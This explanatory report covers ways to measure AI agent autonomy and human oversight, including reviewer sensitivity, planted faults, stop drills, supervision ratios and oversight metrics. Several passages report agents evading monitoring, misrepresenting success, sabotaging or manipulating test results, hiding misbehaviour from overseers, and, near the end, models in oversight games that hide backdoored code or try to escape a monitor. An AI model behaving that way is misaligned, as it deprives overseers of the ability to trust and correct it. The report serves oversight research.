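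A time horizon is still relevant to how much autonomy a company should allow, but a 50% success rate is far too low for unsupervised payroll work. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve working with other people.

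### What people leave to agents

Measuring how much autonomy agents have in practice requires looking at how people use them. Anthropic's February 2026 study analysed millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the researchers could follow whole sessions. The public API, which other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models, covered thousands of customers, but the researchers could examine only single *tool calls*, such as running a piece of code or sending a message.

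Anthropic measured the length of *turns* in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median length was around 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

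Experienced users of Claude Code gave the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some users may have just been changing a setting they disliked. People who never came to trust the agent may also have stopped using it well before their 750th session.

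Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in. This fits the figures, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Not every interruption corrects a mistake. About a third provided missing context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

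The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches.

On the public API, people seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. The researchers had Claude score nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Automated checks on whether a system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Releasing bug fixes to live web applications, which is the payroll agent's job, scored a middling 4.8 for autonomy and a fairly high 3.6 for risk. Few groups scored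 high on both, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest were security tests.

Of the tool calls in the sample, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% (about 8,000) seemed irreversible.

These are one company's figures about its own models, and the API scores and percentages are Claude's judgments. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. When they validated the method, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the true share with a human in the loop is probably below 73%. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, and its results are unusually easy to test.

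The study's data also end in early 2026. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people up to April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. But it mainly examines whether people without coding experience can direct an agent, and hours of use don't measure how closely users watched the agent.

### Could models handle more autonomy than they get?

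Anthropic concludes that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, the main limit on autonomy today is users' caution rather than the models' ability.

One argument for the overhang is that the longest turns grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model. This is decent evidence that something besides capability was changing, such as users' trust or the product itself, but it doesn't show that the models could have handled longer turns.

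Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Results did not suffer as autonomy increased, but better models would also produce both changes, and autonomy would then only have kept pace with capability.

The study's last comparison is between METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, and the 99.9th percentile turn, about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable, but still treats them as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. This is the weakest of the three arguments because the five hours are human working time, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes,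 so the gap may not exist.

Measurements of autonomy also depend on what success rate counts as "handling" a task. Hardly any company would accept a 50% success rate from an agent that nobody checks. More recent tests on real work also suggest caution. OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

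Routine programming probably has some overhang, as a new user may be approving dozens of harmless edits by hand. But these figures can't show how large it is, and some of what looks like unused autonomy may be sensible caution.

### Duration and authority

A more basic weakness of turn length is that it measures how long an agent worked but not what it had the authority to do. The payroll agent could spend 45 minutes rewriting tests on a copy of the database, where nothing it does matters much, or one second changing the bank account that receives everyone's wages.

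Anthropic calls turn length an "imperfect proxy for autonomy", partly because speed affects it. The company sells a fast mode for one model that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. At that speed, the work of a 45-minute turn might take 18 minutes, with no change in what the user allowed. Sub-agents that work in parallel also shorten turns, but an agent that gets stuck can produce a very long turn while achieving nothing.

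Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code use at software companies, does not define autonomy. It sorts agents by turn duration and human involvement, which is a reasonable way to find unusual cases to study. As a measure of autonomy, however, turn duration makes slower agents look more autonomous, and the human involvement it records could be anything from a careful review to a one-word reply.

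A measure of authority would start from what the agent may do without asking. For the payroll agent, it could count the payments the agent released last month without approval, how many of those nobody could reverse, and the permissions the agent could change for itself. Code inspection, Anthropic's risk scores and its estimate of irreversible actions each cover part of this. The payroll company could get the rest from its own logs and permission settings. A model developer usually can't, because it sees the tool call but often not what happens afterwards.

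## How can human control be measured?

The most direct way to measure human control is to test whether people notice a system's mistakes, stop them and repair the damage. A company can more easily record whether a person was present or how many actions they approved, but neither is a good measure of control.

### Presence and approval rates

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, she must be able to change what happens, find out what is going on, stay on task and want to do the job well. A payroll engineer who can undo any release but sees only a note reading "calculation update" has causal power but lacks epistemic access. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can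 create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. If the payroll engineers approve 99% of fixes, the agent may be excellent or the engineers may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest some warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work is more complex. The company could easily find these in its logs. But reviews also get shorter when an engineer gets to know the code.

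Asking overseers how confident they are doesn't work well either. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write programs with a coding agent and planted faults that passed the automatic checks. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Neither typing speed nor heart and breathing data from a watch distinguished the faults they fixed from those they missed. Participants spent more of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the fault, perhaps because they were reading. A company that treated constant typing as a sign of careful review could easily reward the wrong people.

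### What to measure instead

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is the right goal, but nobody can observe the reduction directly, because it depends on what would have happened without oversight. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, list things people can observe: detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental workload and recovery.

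Suppose that at 9:00 the payroll agent releases a fix that underpays overtime. An engineer notices at 9:40 and presses undo at 9:50, and by 9:52 the old version is running again. Meanwhile, 200 wrong payslips have gone out, and by Friday the company has corrected 190 of them. The detection delay is 40 minutes, the time to intervene is 50 minutes, the intervention succeeds, and the recovery is 95% complete. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls the other ten payslips unrecovered effects, which remain after the software is back to normal.

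Control requires all of these steps to work. If the engineers notice 60% of faults, undo 90% of those they notice, and fully repair the damage from 80% of those they undo, they fully correct only 43% of faults. A company that reported only the 60% would overstate its control.

False alarms and workload are measures of the burden this control creates. Every good fix that an engineer blocks delays a customer and takes up the engineer's time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an evaluation called READY that measures how much human review a system needs to reach a given reliability. This amount can differ even between systems with similar accuracy. Two systems were only 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy when working alone, but one needed 39.2% human review to reach 76% reliability and the other needed 29.6%.

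The measure of success also depends on the overseer's purpose. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, so the time she needs to take over safely matters most. *Error detection* means finding bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. *Synergy* means the person and the system do better together than either would alone, so the company has to test the person alone, the system alone, and the two together. If the payroll agent gets 95% of fixes right on its own but only 94% when an engineer reviews them, her interventions do more harm than good.

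### Sensitivity and response bias

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. The theory describes how an observer tells a signal, here a harmful action, from background noise. It separates two qualities that an approval rate mixes: *sensitivity*, which is how well someone can detect errors, and *response bias*, which is how readily they report one, given the evidence they see.

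Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A careful reviewer stops 60% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones, which comes to 12 harmful and 49 harmless actions, or 61 in total. Her colleague also stops 61 but picks them at random, so he catches only about one of the harmful ones (20 × 0.061 = 1.2). Both approve 93.9% of the actions, but she lets 8 harmful ones through and he lets through about 19.

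The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate (the share of harmful actions stopped), F is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions stopped), and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. For the careful reviewer, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9. Her colleague's hit and false-alarm rates are equal, so his d′ is 0, which means he does no better than guessing.

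Response bias has its own measure, the criterion:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The careful reviewer's c is about 0.7. A positive value means she leans towards approving and needs fairly strong evidence to stop an action. If she became more suspicious and her c fell to 0 while her d′ stayed at 1.9, she would catch about 17 harmful actions but also block 168 harmless ones.

| Reviewer | Harmful stopped (of 20) | Harmless stopped (of 980) | Approved | Correct decisions | d′ |
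|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12 | 49 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 1.9 |
| Random | about 1 | about 60 | 93.9% | 92.1% | 0 |
| Careful but more suspicious | about 17 | about 168 | 81.6% | 82.9% | 1.9 |

The share of correct decisions is a poor measure because harmful actions are rare. Someone who approved everything would be right 98% of the time and would score higher than all three reviewers.

The suspicious reviewer is no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but she might still be the better choice. She blocks about 26 more harmless actions for each extra harmful one she catches, which is more worthwhile when the actions are irreversible payments than when they are spelling corrections. The hit rate alone can't show whether an overseer has become more skilled or just more suspicious. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in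 X-ray Screening*, give the example of airport screeners on the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many began to treat bags as dangerous at the slightest doubt, which raised both their hit rate and their false alarms, while their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones stayed about the same.

The same measures work when one AI model checks another's work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models review restaurant recommendations, some containing a planted error, and varied how much detail about the checking accompanied each one. Overall, the models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. Judged by its hit rate alone, the most susceptible model would have looked like an excellent overseer, but the share of correct recommendations it rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the detail increased.

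The formula for d′ assumes that harmful and harmless actions produce normally distributed evidence with equal spread. Hofer and Schwaninger found that this assumption did not fit the results of 62 people looking for bombs in X-ray images, and they recommend also reporting a measure called A′, which does not require it. An A′ of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the careful reviewer scores about 0.87. A more basic difficulty is that someone has to decide which actions were errors. This is easy for a wrong tax rate, but Langer and colleagues point out that scoring how well people detect *unfair* outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness.

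### Planted faults

Testers can rarely measure a reviewer's hit rate from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many harmful actions the reviewer missed. They can solve this by planting faults themselves. Many airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software adds pictures of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images of a few percent of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts. The payroll company could put known errors into 3% of its agent's fixes, record which ones the engineers stop, and automatically remove the rest before release. A second engineer could check the rejected fixes to estimate how many were false alarms.

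The airport method works reasonably well. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in scores came from real differences between screeners. The scores also predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

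A hundred planted faults is a lot for most companies. If one engineer reviewed all 60 of the payroll agent's daily fixes and 3% had planted faults, she would see fewer than two a day and take about eleven weeks to reach 100. For decisions that affect a person's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. The standard formula for lengthening a test implies that reaching 0.9 would take almost four times as many faults, or most of a year. By then, the company may well have replaced the model, and the new one may make different mistakes.

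Planted faults also measure performance only on the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant. Three kinds are especially hard to cover:

- *Rare failures.* People are less likely to notice things that seldom occur, and planting faults makes them less rare. The measured hit rate may therefore be higher than the hit rate for real faults in a system without planted ones. Small samples are a problem too. Even an engineer who caught all 100 planted faults could still be missing up to about 3% of similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence level.
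- *Novel failures.* Nobody can plant a fault that nobody has imagined. Planted faults can also look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought that about a third of the airport images looked unrealistic.
- *Concealed failures.* In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the evidence of an error was always on the screen, and they acknowledge that their result does not extend to concealed errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could keep its bad behaviour out of sight.

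Testing can also change how people behave. Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted faults "canaries", suggest that people who miss one could be given a break or retraining. But they caution that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Engineers whose pay depended on their hit rate could raise it by rejecting nearly everything, so it makes sense to record false alarms as well.

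These weaknesses matter most for high-stakes systems, where the worst failures are likely to be rare and unfamiliar. A poor score on planted faults is strong evidence of weak control, but a good score shows only that people can catch the kinds of fault that were planted. Covert tests by outsiders can help a little, because outsiders may think of different faults.

### Stop drills

Noticing a fault helps little if the engineer can't stop the agent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklist audits, such as confirming that a stop button exists, with empirical tests of whether overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override decisions correctly. The checklist is much cheaper, but a company can pass it without ever having tested the button.

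A stop drill is a simple empirical test. The payroll company could run the agent on a realistic copy of its system, sound an alarm without warning, and measure the time from the alarm to the agent's last action. Engineers would then check that the agent had no sub-agents still running, no scheduled jobs waiting and no working passwords left. Zhu and Cai say that a person must be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change a plan, pause the work, revoke credentials and restore a safe state. The company can practise each of these separately, since an engineer may be able to pause an agent quickly but not know how to restore the database.

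The results of a drill mean little unless we also know how fast the agent works. Suppose a stop takes effect 12 minutes after the alarm. An agent that releases a fix every eight minutes will release one or two more in that time, while one that sends 100 payments a minute will send 1,200. A drill should also include actions that nobody can undo, to check that the agent asks for approval before taking them. Zhu and Cai point out that asking only afterwards is notification rather than control.

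These tests take expertise and staff time, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer, Lazar and Baum also note that it is unclear how often to repeat them, for example after each software update or change of personnel. In a stop drill, an alarm alerts the engineer to the problem, but in a real failure, detecting the problem may be the hardest part. A company can avoid this limitation by planting a fault, sounding no alarm and timing everything up to full recovery. Stop drills with a cooperative agent also provide little evidence about whether engineers could stop an agent that resisted.

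### Meaningful human control

A company could do well on all these tests and still be unable to say who is responsible for its agent's actions, or whether the agent serves the right ends. The idea of *meaningful human control* covers both. It comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and its central claim is that people should remain in control of a system's behaviour and therefore morally responsible for it. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise by proposing two necessary conditions. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) sets them out as follows.

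The *tracking* condition requires a system, including the people in it, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. A payroll agent that tracks the right reasons changes its behaviour when people's correct pay is at stake, so an agent that deletes an inconvenient test is responding to something else.

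The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of it, and that its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects can be traced back to that understanding. Someone who supervises a self-driving car but doesn't know the traffic rules would not qualify.

Meeting the tracking and tracing conditions at the same time can be hard. In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) argue that an agent has to adapt to new circumstances to keep tracking moral reasons, but that if it adapts by itself, people will probably lose the understanding that tracing requires.

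Because the conditions are abstract, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that designers can work towards:

- The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, which sets limits on what it ought to do as well as on what it can do. A hammer can injure someone, but that isn't an acceptable use of it.
- People and AI agents have appropriate and compatible representations, so that they don't work from conflicting pictures of the situation.
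- A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the AI agents do to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

One of their scenarios shows why responsibility should match ability. A car can complete whole trips by itself, and its manufacturer advertises this. The driver must still stay alert and take over when asked, but the car never checks whether she is alert. If it crashed moments after a warning, blaming her alone would assign her more responsibility than her actual ability to prevent the crash justified.

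### An accident that nobody foresaw

Suppose the tax office changes the format of a file on the same night that a customer merges two departments. The payroll agent could have handled either change alone, but together they lead it to treat 300 employees as new starters and deduct far too much tax, so some of them can't pay their rent. Nobody at the tax office, the customer or the payroll company knew about both changes.

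Tracing requires someone to have understood the agent's abilities and the possible effects of its mistakes, but not to have predicted this accident. Requiring prediction would be unworkable because complex systems often fail through combinations that nobody expected. If the head of engineering knew that the agent acted on outside files, that odd combinations were bound to occur and that wrong deductions could hurt people badly, and she approved it anyway, the accident traces back to her. If each engineer understood only one part and nobody understood the whole, tracing fails, even though the company employs many competent people.

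Tracking depends on how the agent responds to a situation its designers did not plan for. It responds to the relevant reason if it halts whenever many people's pay suddenly drops, even though nobody foresaw this particular cause, but not if it goes ahead because both files are valid. The engineer on call that night may have been able to read the log but not halt the run. If so, she should bear little of the blame.

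The weak point is the word "proper", because after an accident an executive can easily claim, or deny, that she understood the system well enough. The conditions are therefore better for showing that control is missing than for certifying that it exists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies them to a ration shop that used Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and denied someone food. The shop failed both conditions because the system did not account for the constitution's commitment to food, and nobody could identify a particular person who was effectively responsible for the refusal.

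Some parts of meaningful human control can be measured. For tracking, testers can change one fact at a time and check whether the agent's output changes only when it should. An employee's pay should change when her overtime hours do, but not when her surname does. Testers can also measure people's ability to set what a system pursues by giving the agent a new instruction and timing how soon it complies. For tracing, an auditor can sample important actions and count how many the company can link to a named person with authority over them. The auditor can then ask that person to predict what the agent will do in unfamiliar cases, and run a stop drill to check that her authority is real.

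*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) models a person who makes decisions with the help of an automated alarm, and calculates her share of responsibility using the sensitivity and response criterion from signal detection theory. This measure could reveal an approval step in which the engineer contributes almost nothing, but it doesn't show whether she understood what was at stake.

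A test also cannot determine which reasons an agent ought to track. If an employer wants to round working time down to the nearest quarter of an hour and a worker wants every minute paid, someone has to decide what the payroll agent should do before anyone can score it.

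## Can the balance between the two be measured?

Several measures compare machine autonomy with human control, and together they can show whether control is keeping up. None is reliable alone, because each leaves out something important, usually the stakes or whether supervisors could have stopped a mistake.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

One simple measure comes from robotics. In the early 2000s, Olsen, Goodrich and Wood asked how many robots one person could supervise at once, and called this number *fan-out*. It depends on how long a machine can work well without attention (its neglect time, NT) and how long a person must spend with it before she can leave it alone again (the interaction time, IT):

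fan-out = NT / IT + 1

The fraction is the number of other machines she can deal with before the first one needs her again, and the 1 is the first machine.

Suppose each payroll agent works for 45 minutes before it needs an engineer, who then spends 5 minutes with it. Her fan-out, the number of agents she can supervise, is 45/5 + 1 = 10. The company then switches to agents that can work alone for 90 minutes. They do more in that time, so she needs 15 minutes to understand what each one has done, and her fan-out falls to 90/15 + 1 = 7. She can supervise three fewer agents, even though each works alone for twice as long. Her fan-out would have stayed at 10 if each interaction had taken 10 minutes.

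The formula assumes that the agents take turns neatly. In practice, several may need her at once, and a fan-out of 10 leaves her no spare time to catch up. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time, WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A machine may wait because its operator is busy with another machine, needs a moment to reorient herself, or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of drones, including these waits cut the number of drones one operator could handle by up to 67%, mainly because of failures to notice. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators dealt only with exceptions, the waits cut the number by 36%.

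Waiting time depends on the number of machines. In a standard queueing model, where both times vary randomly around their averages, each of ten payroll agents with the original 45 and 5 minutes would wait about 10 minutes per interaction. The corrected fan-out would then be only 4. But four agents would wait much less than ten would, so 4 is too low. The corrected fan-out matches the number of agents at about six, when each waits a little under 4 minutes.

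Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, told CNBC in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and its chief executive said the cars received remote help 2–4% of the time. By the basic formula, one assistant could have handled 25 to 50 cars. Assigning fewer cars to each assistant makes sense, because a robotaxi waiting for help may be blocking a street.

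However, fan-out doesn't show whether help can arrive in time. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. More remote assistants would hardly have helped, because everything happened within seconds.

### Agents that wait for people

Waiting is now common in office work too. In October 2026, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of its own workforce. Dominguez (2026) reports in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that by August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour that people worked. Fortin (2026) adds in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* that reading everything the agents wrote would take even non-technical staff more than half their working week.

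Fortin and Dominguez both report that agents in interactive sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, gives the 80% as a share of *delays*, which is a weaker claim because it doesn't show how much of a session was spent on delays. Either way, people's attention is the main bottleneck.

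The six-to-one ratio records how much the agents worked, whether or not anyone supervised them adequately. It therefore differs from a fan-out of six, which would mean that one person can adequately supervise six machines. If Anthropic's agents stopped asking half of their questions, idle time would fall and the ratio would probably rise. This would be an improvement if the questions were pointless and a loss of control if they weren't, but a reader couldn't tell which from either figure.

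Anthropic has also measured how users and Claude divide decisions in coding sessions. A classifier model lists the meaningful decisions in a session and attributes each to the user or to Claude. On average, users make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This is fairly good evidence that people still set the direction of the work.

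Measuring the balance by the share of decisions humans make gives every decision equal weight. If an engineer chooses nine file names and the payroll agent chooses which bank account receives the wages, she has made 90% of the decisions but has no control over the most important one.

### Fourteen metrics for automated AI research

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research. Some show how much of the work AI does or how fast AI is improving, and others concern the oversight gap, which is oversight demand minus achieved oversight.

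| Metric | What it helps to show | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on research tasks | automation, AI progress | high |
| 2. AI compared with people and with mixed teams | automation, AI progress, oversight demand | moderate |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches planned sabotage | oversight capacity | low to moderate |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | oversight demand | high |
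| 5. Computing power needed for a given performance | automation, AI progress | moderate to high |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | automation, AI progress, oversight capacity | high |
| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | automation, achieved oversight, oversight demand | low to moderate |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | automation, achieved oversight | moderate |
| 9. Retrospective checks of oversight | achieved oversight, oversight demand | low to moderate |
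| 10. Subversion incidents | oversight demand | low to moderate |
| 11. Number of researchers and their performance | automation, AI progress, oversight capacity, achieved oversight | moderate to high |
| 12. How the company divides its computing power | automation | moderate to high |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | automation | high |
| 14. Permission lists | automation, oversight demand | moderate to high |

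To measure oversight, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and permission lists. To measure *AI use in high-stakes decisions*, a company would survey its staff whenever it launched a big training run, divided computing power between teams or released a model. Staff would report what oversight they exercised and whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. The answers are subjective, and researchers may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations.

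To measure *researchers' time*, software would sort what is on their screens into categories such as writing code and reviewing AI output. This would show whether review is growing along with the agents' work. The software would miss any thinking people do away from the computer, and it could not distinguish hard concentration from scrolling.

A *permission list* records what AI systems may do and how much human review each action needs. For the payroll agent, it might show that spelling corrections need no approval, releases need one engineer's and changes to bank details need two. But formal permissions may not match practice. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) gives figures that Anthropic published about Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. A list that marked every dangerous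 command "human approval required" would have been accurate but very misleading.

*Subversion incidents* are cases in which an AI system tries to undermine real work, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating test results. The company would record each incident's severity, how it was detected, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring or misrepresenting their success, each in around 2% of sessions. A rising count suggests the system needs more oversight, but it could also mean that people have become better at detecting incidents.

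*Retrospective checks* take the most effort. A company takes random samples of AI-generated work and records who reviewed each item and how, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. This comes closest to measuring the oversight gap, because a defect that reaches production is one that oversight should have caught and didn't. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and a mistake there may be discovered only years later.

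### How the metrics reveal a widening gap

In this invented example, the payroll company gives its agents more permissions between spring and autumn. Its engineers review a few more changes than before, and the company later checks a random sample of everything it released to estimate how many defects reached customers.

| Per month | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the agents make | 1,000 | 3,000 |
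| Changes that engineers review | 800 | 900 |
| Defects reaching customers, reviewed changes | 8 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| Defects reaching customers, unreviewed changes | 8 (4%) | 84 (4%) |
| Defects reaching customers, all changes | 16 (1.6%) | 93 (3.1%) |

Nearly six times as many defects reach customers, because most of the new work goes out unreviewed. Several of these figures are reassuring on their own, since the engineers are reviewing more changes and neither the reviewed nor the unreviewed changes have become less reliable. The permission list would show why so much work goes out unreviewed, and the time records would show that time spent on review had hardly grown.

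The same metrics could also show that a company was right to reduce oversight. If the permission list grew and review time fell, but the share of defective outputs also fell and the remaining defects were minor, the agents probably needed less oversight than before. Chan and colleagues would be much more worried if AI use in high-stakes decisions and the share of defective outputs both rose.

The difference between 1% and 4% may not be the effect of review, because engineers usually choose what to review. If they pick the riskiest changes, reviewed work may contain more defects than unreviewed work even though review helps, while picking easy ones will make review look more useful than it is. The company could avoid this bias by choosing some low-stakes changes at random and reviewing only half of them.

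Timing is a more serious problem. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics show only what has already happened, so people may notice a worrying trend only when little time is left to respond. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and, fearing government intervention, might understate how much they have automated. Outside auditors could check the figures without making them public, which matters because a permission list can reveal security weaknesses and a time log can reveal research plans.

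### Anthropic's figures on its own agents

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented measurements of the share of the company's AI research that AI does, how well people can oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic described its methods in enough detail for other developers to use them. Wheatley links the interest in oversight to the way agents now delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents.

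Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), lists three measures of oversight. *Coverage* is the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor. *Review latency* is how long review takes. The *escalation rate* is how often the oversight system steps in, here by blocking an action. In August 2026, coverage was 100%, the system blocked 0.002% of actions, and people did about 50 reviews a week. About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone.

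Full coverage is valuable because nobody can catch an unmonitored action, but machines do most of the monitoring. Fifty human reviews a week is at most one for every 600 agents running at any moment. That may be enough, because a good automatic monitor could pass on only the cases that need a person. Whether it does depends on how many harmful actions it misses, which the blocking rate doesn't measure.

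A rate of 0.002% means the system blocked one action in 50,000. If one action in 10,000 was harmful, the system blocked at most a fifth of the harmful actions. If only one in 100,000 was harmful, it could have blocked all of them, and half of its blocks would have been false alarms. Either a poor monitor or an excellent one could therefore produce this blocking rate, as with an engineer's approval rate. Planted misbehaviour would help to tell them apart. Park says that outside verification would require publishing the detection rate for known misbehaviour and letting third parties attack the monitoring system independently.

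Anthropic's figures are more useful for judging balance than coverage alone, because they include both autonomy and oversight. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August and did none of it with full autonomy. If the 26% doubled within a year while the monitor's detection rate and the number of human reviews stayed the same, outsiders would have reason to worry. A single month's figures can't show this, because balance depends on how oversight changes as autonomy grows. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor these measures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would make later figures considerably more credible.

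### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Another approach is to have one AI system oversee another and measure how often the oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between them grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call the overseer the Guard and the system that tries to escape oversight the Houdini. Every model plays both roles and gets a separate skill rating for each, because a model that hides things well may be bad at finding them.

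They use Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict the winner from the difference between two players' scores. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, about 24% of the time when the Houdini is 200 points ahead, and about 9% of the time when the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected a model to show no skill at a game until it reached some minimum general ability, then to improve steadily, and to level off once it played perfectly. Models followed roughly this pattern in a simple counting game, so Engels and colleagues applied the same approach to four games that resemble oversight.

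In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the Guard, acting as judge, picks one. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a harmful flaw in a program, which the Guard then inspects. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI got out.

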